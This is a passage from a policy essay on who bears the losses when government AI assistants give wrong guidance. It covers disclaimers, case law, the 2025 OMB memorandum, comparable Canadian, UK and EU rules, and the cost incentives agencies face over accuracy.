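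All these routes depend on the person discovering the error and proving what the assistant told them. Moffatt had a screenshot. A written answer can be better evidence than the memory of a phone call, but only if somebody keeps it. The Canada Revenue Agency doesn't store chat histories, so its users have to save the answers themselves.

Errors that discourage people from claiming are particularly hard to remedy. If an assistant wrongly tells a parent they can't claim Child Benefit, the parent may never apply. The agency then makes no decision that the parent could appeal, and sends no bill that would reveal the mistake.

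### Proposals for reform

Blank and Osofsky, who study simplified legal explanations in both leaflets and automated tools, argue that the American rules particularly disadvantage people without professional advisers. A wealthy taxpayer can pay for an opinion based on statutes and regulations, which may also protect them from penalties, while someone who relies on a free official tool gets a simplified answer that the agency can later disregard. Blank and Osofsky have proposed letting taxpayers use their reliance on informal guidance as a defence against penalties.

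They also studied automated guidance for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work. In its 2022 recommendations, the conference advised agencies to be open about the limits of automated answers when the law is unclear or the result depends heavily on the facts. It also advised them to give users access to the underlying legal materials, let users keep a record of the exchange, and explain whether users can rely on that record.

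These measures would cost little. A dated transcript would help in a later dispute, and relief from penalties wouldn't require the Treasury to pay benefits that Congress hasn't authorised. But the recommendations are advisory and predate current assistants. They also leave the underlying loss with the user, so someone in Richmond's position would have better evidence but still no pension for those six months.

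### What disclaimers do

Official assistants usually carry a disclaimer, such as MyCity's warning not to treat its answers as legal advice. A disclaimer can weaken a claim by showing that the agency never accepted responsibility for the answer, or that relying on it was unreasonable. It may also defeat a legitimate expectation, which requires a statement with no relevant qualification.

In English law, a disclaimer can defeat a claim for losses caused by a careless statement. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords decided that people could in principle recover losses caused by careless statements, but it rejected the agency's claim because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

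However, courts don't always let a public body escape liability with such wording. In *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council* (1989), a couple bought a house with a mortgage from their local council, whose surveyor had carelessly missed serious defects. The House of Lords held the council liable despite its disclaimer, which the judges considered unreasonable. The couple had paid for the valuation, so the decision doesn't settle what would happen with a free chatbot.

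The recent chatbot rulings are also divided. The Hangzhou court counted prominent warnings in the company's favour. The Hamm court rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes and therefore check its answers. It found no general evidence that they do, and thought many people trust machines more than humans. Its view fits the experiments in which warnings did little to change people's behaviour.

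The main objection to a broad disclaimer is that an agency can't reasonably invite people to rely on an assistant and then blame them for doing so. The Hamm judges reasoned similarly that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust the answers. Governments generally promote assistants as a faster way to get answers, but much of that advantage disappears if users have to check every reply against the official page.

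An agency can respond that some uncertainty is unavoidable and that people are better off knowing about it. That is a good reason for a specific warning, such as "You may owe tax on this gift if the house isn't your main home," because the user then knows which fact to check. With a general warning like "AI can make mistakes," the user can't tell whether this particular answer is wrong, so the warning protects the agency more than it helps the user.

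### Do government policies set a number?

If courts rarely make agencies pay, a government could instead require agencies to meet a standard. The main American policy is a memorandum that Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It sets no minimum accuracy, and it is unclear whether it covers assistants that give only general guidance.

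*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights or access to government services. A person who reads "you don't qualify" in an assistant's answer and gives up on a benefit has arguably taken such an action. But the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact refers to agency decisions and actions, and in this example the agency hasn't taken any.

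That list includes AI that affects people's ability to apply for critical federal services and benefits. America.gov will therefore come closer to meeting the definition if it begins to handle applications in 2027, as planned. Even then, an agency can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact if it documents its reasons.

For a high-impact system, an agency has to do the following:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results
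- assess its impact, including its expected benefits compared with existing processes
- have someone in the agency who didn't help develop it review that assessment
- have a named official sign to accept the risk
- monitor the system after launch
- offer human review and a chance to appeal AI-enabled decisions, where appropriate

These steps are sensible, and the comparison with existing processes resembles using a call centre as a baseline. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model must test it in other ways, such as asking it questions and checking the answers. The memorandum also tells agencies to plan to discontinue a high-impact system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but doesn't define that level. An agency whose assistant was right 80% of the time could apparently comply if the agency did the tests and paperwork and an official accepted the risk.

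Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still let people choose whether to take part where possible, and follow the usual practices where practicable. The exemption makes a staged rollout easier, but it relaxes the rules when an agency knows least about its assistant. The IRS ran its live chat as a pilot for more than seven years, so "limited duration" needs a set end date. The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

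Members of the public can't use the memorandum to claim compensation, because Vought specifies that it creates no rights for them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies now have more responsibility for designing their own safeguards, and that those with less money may struggle to do so. Some of these agencies run the tools that matter most to people on low incomes.

Canadian, British and European rules don't prescribe a minimum accuracy for guidance assistants either:

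| Rule | Testing or accuracy requirement | Does it cover a guidance assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Tests for bias and other faults before launch, and monitoring afterwards | Generally not, because it covers systems that make or support administrative decisions |
| Canada's guide on generative AI | Advice to assess risks and check the quality of output | Yes, but as guidance |
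| UK AI Playbook | Full testing before deployment and regular checks of the live tool | Yes, but as guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare | Probably not, unless the assistant evaluates people's eligibility for benefits or services |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to setting a minimum accuracy, but they require an "appropriate" level without giving a number. A provider must declare the system's accuracy and the measures used to calculate it, so a public body that buys the system can compare the claim with its own tests. These duties won't apply until December 2027 to systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits. The Act's transparency rules also cover ordinary chatbots. They require providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, but don't require the answers to be accurate.

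A law could require every agency to choose its own accuracy floors, publish them with the rubric and report the results, but none of these policies does. Setting a single floor for all agencies would ignore differences in the severity of errors and in the rubrics used to grade answers.

### Who pays for a low standard?

When the public bears nearly all the losses, an agency has little financial reason to reduce them. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a year, and the agency could raise its accuracy from 90% to 95% for £300,000. That would prevent 50,000 wrong answers a year. If people act on 40% of wrong answers and lose an average of £50 each time, the improvement would save the public £1 million a year.

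If the agency compensates people for only 1% of their losses, the improvement saves it £10,000 in compensation. An agency that considered only its own budget would reject the improvement, although the benefit to the public is more than three times the cost. The improvement would pay for itself only if the agency bore at least 30% of the losses.

Some errors save the government money, such as when an assistant wrongly discourages people from claiming a benefit. There is no reason to think agencies introduce such errors deliberately, but a finance department won't notice them as quickly as it would notice overpayments.

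Officials also care about their reputations, and many want to help the public. The Government Digital Service held back its first prototype because it wasn't accurate enough, though no court forced it to. Auditors, journalists and members of parliament can also pressure an agency. But that pressure depends on somebody finding the errors, and even after reporters found MyCity's errors, it stayed online for almost two years.

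Making agencies fully liable for wrong answers would create a different problem if they paid nothing for unanswered questions. If an agency considered only these payments, a referral would cost it nothing, and under Chow's rule it would answer only when it was 100% confident. It would then have a financial reason to refuse almost every question. Its only financial reason to answer would be the savings from people not needing to call.

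Limited liability would create less of this pressure. A government could cancel penalties and interest for anyone who reasonably followed an official assistant's answer, and repay direct costs such as an accountant's fee for correcting a return. It could also accept a late claim from anyone who can show that the assistant wrongly told them they were ineligible. Accepting late claims would often require a change in the law, since many deadlines are statutory, but it would give people only the benefits they should have received.
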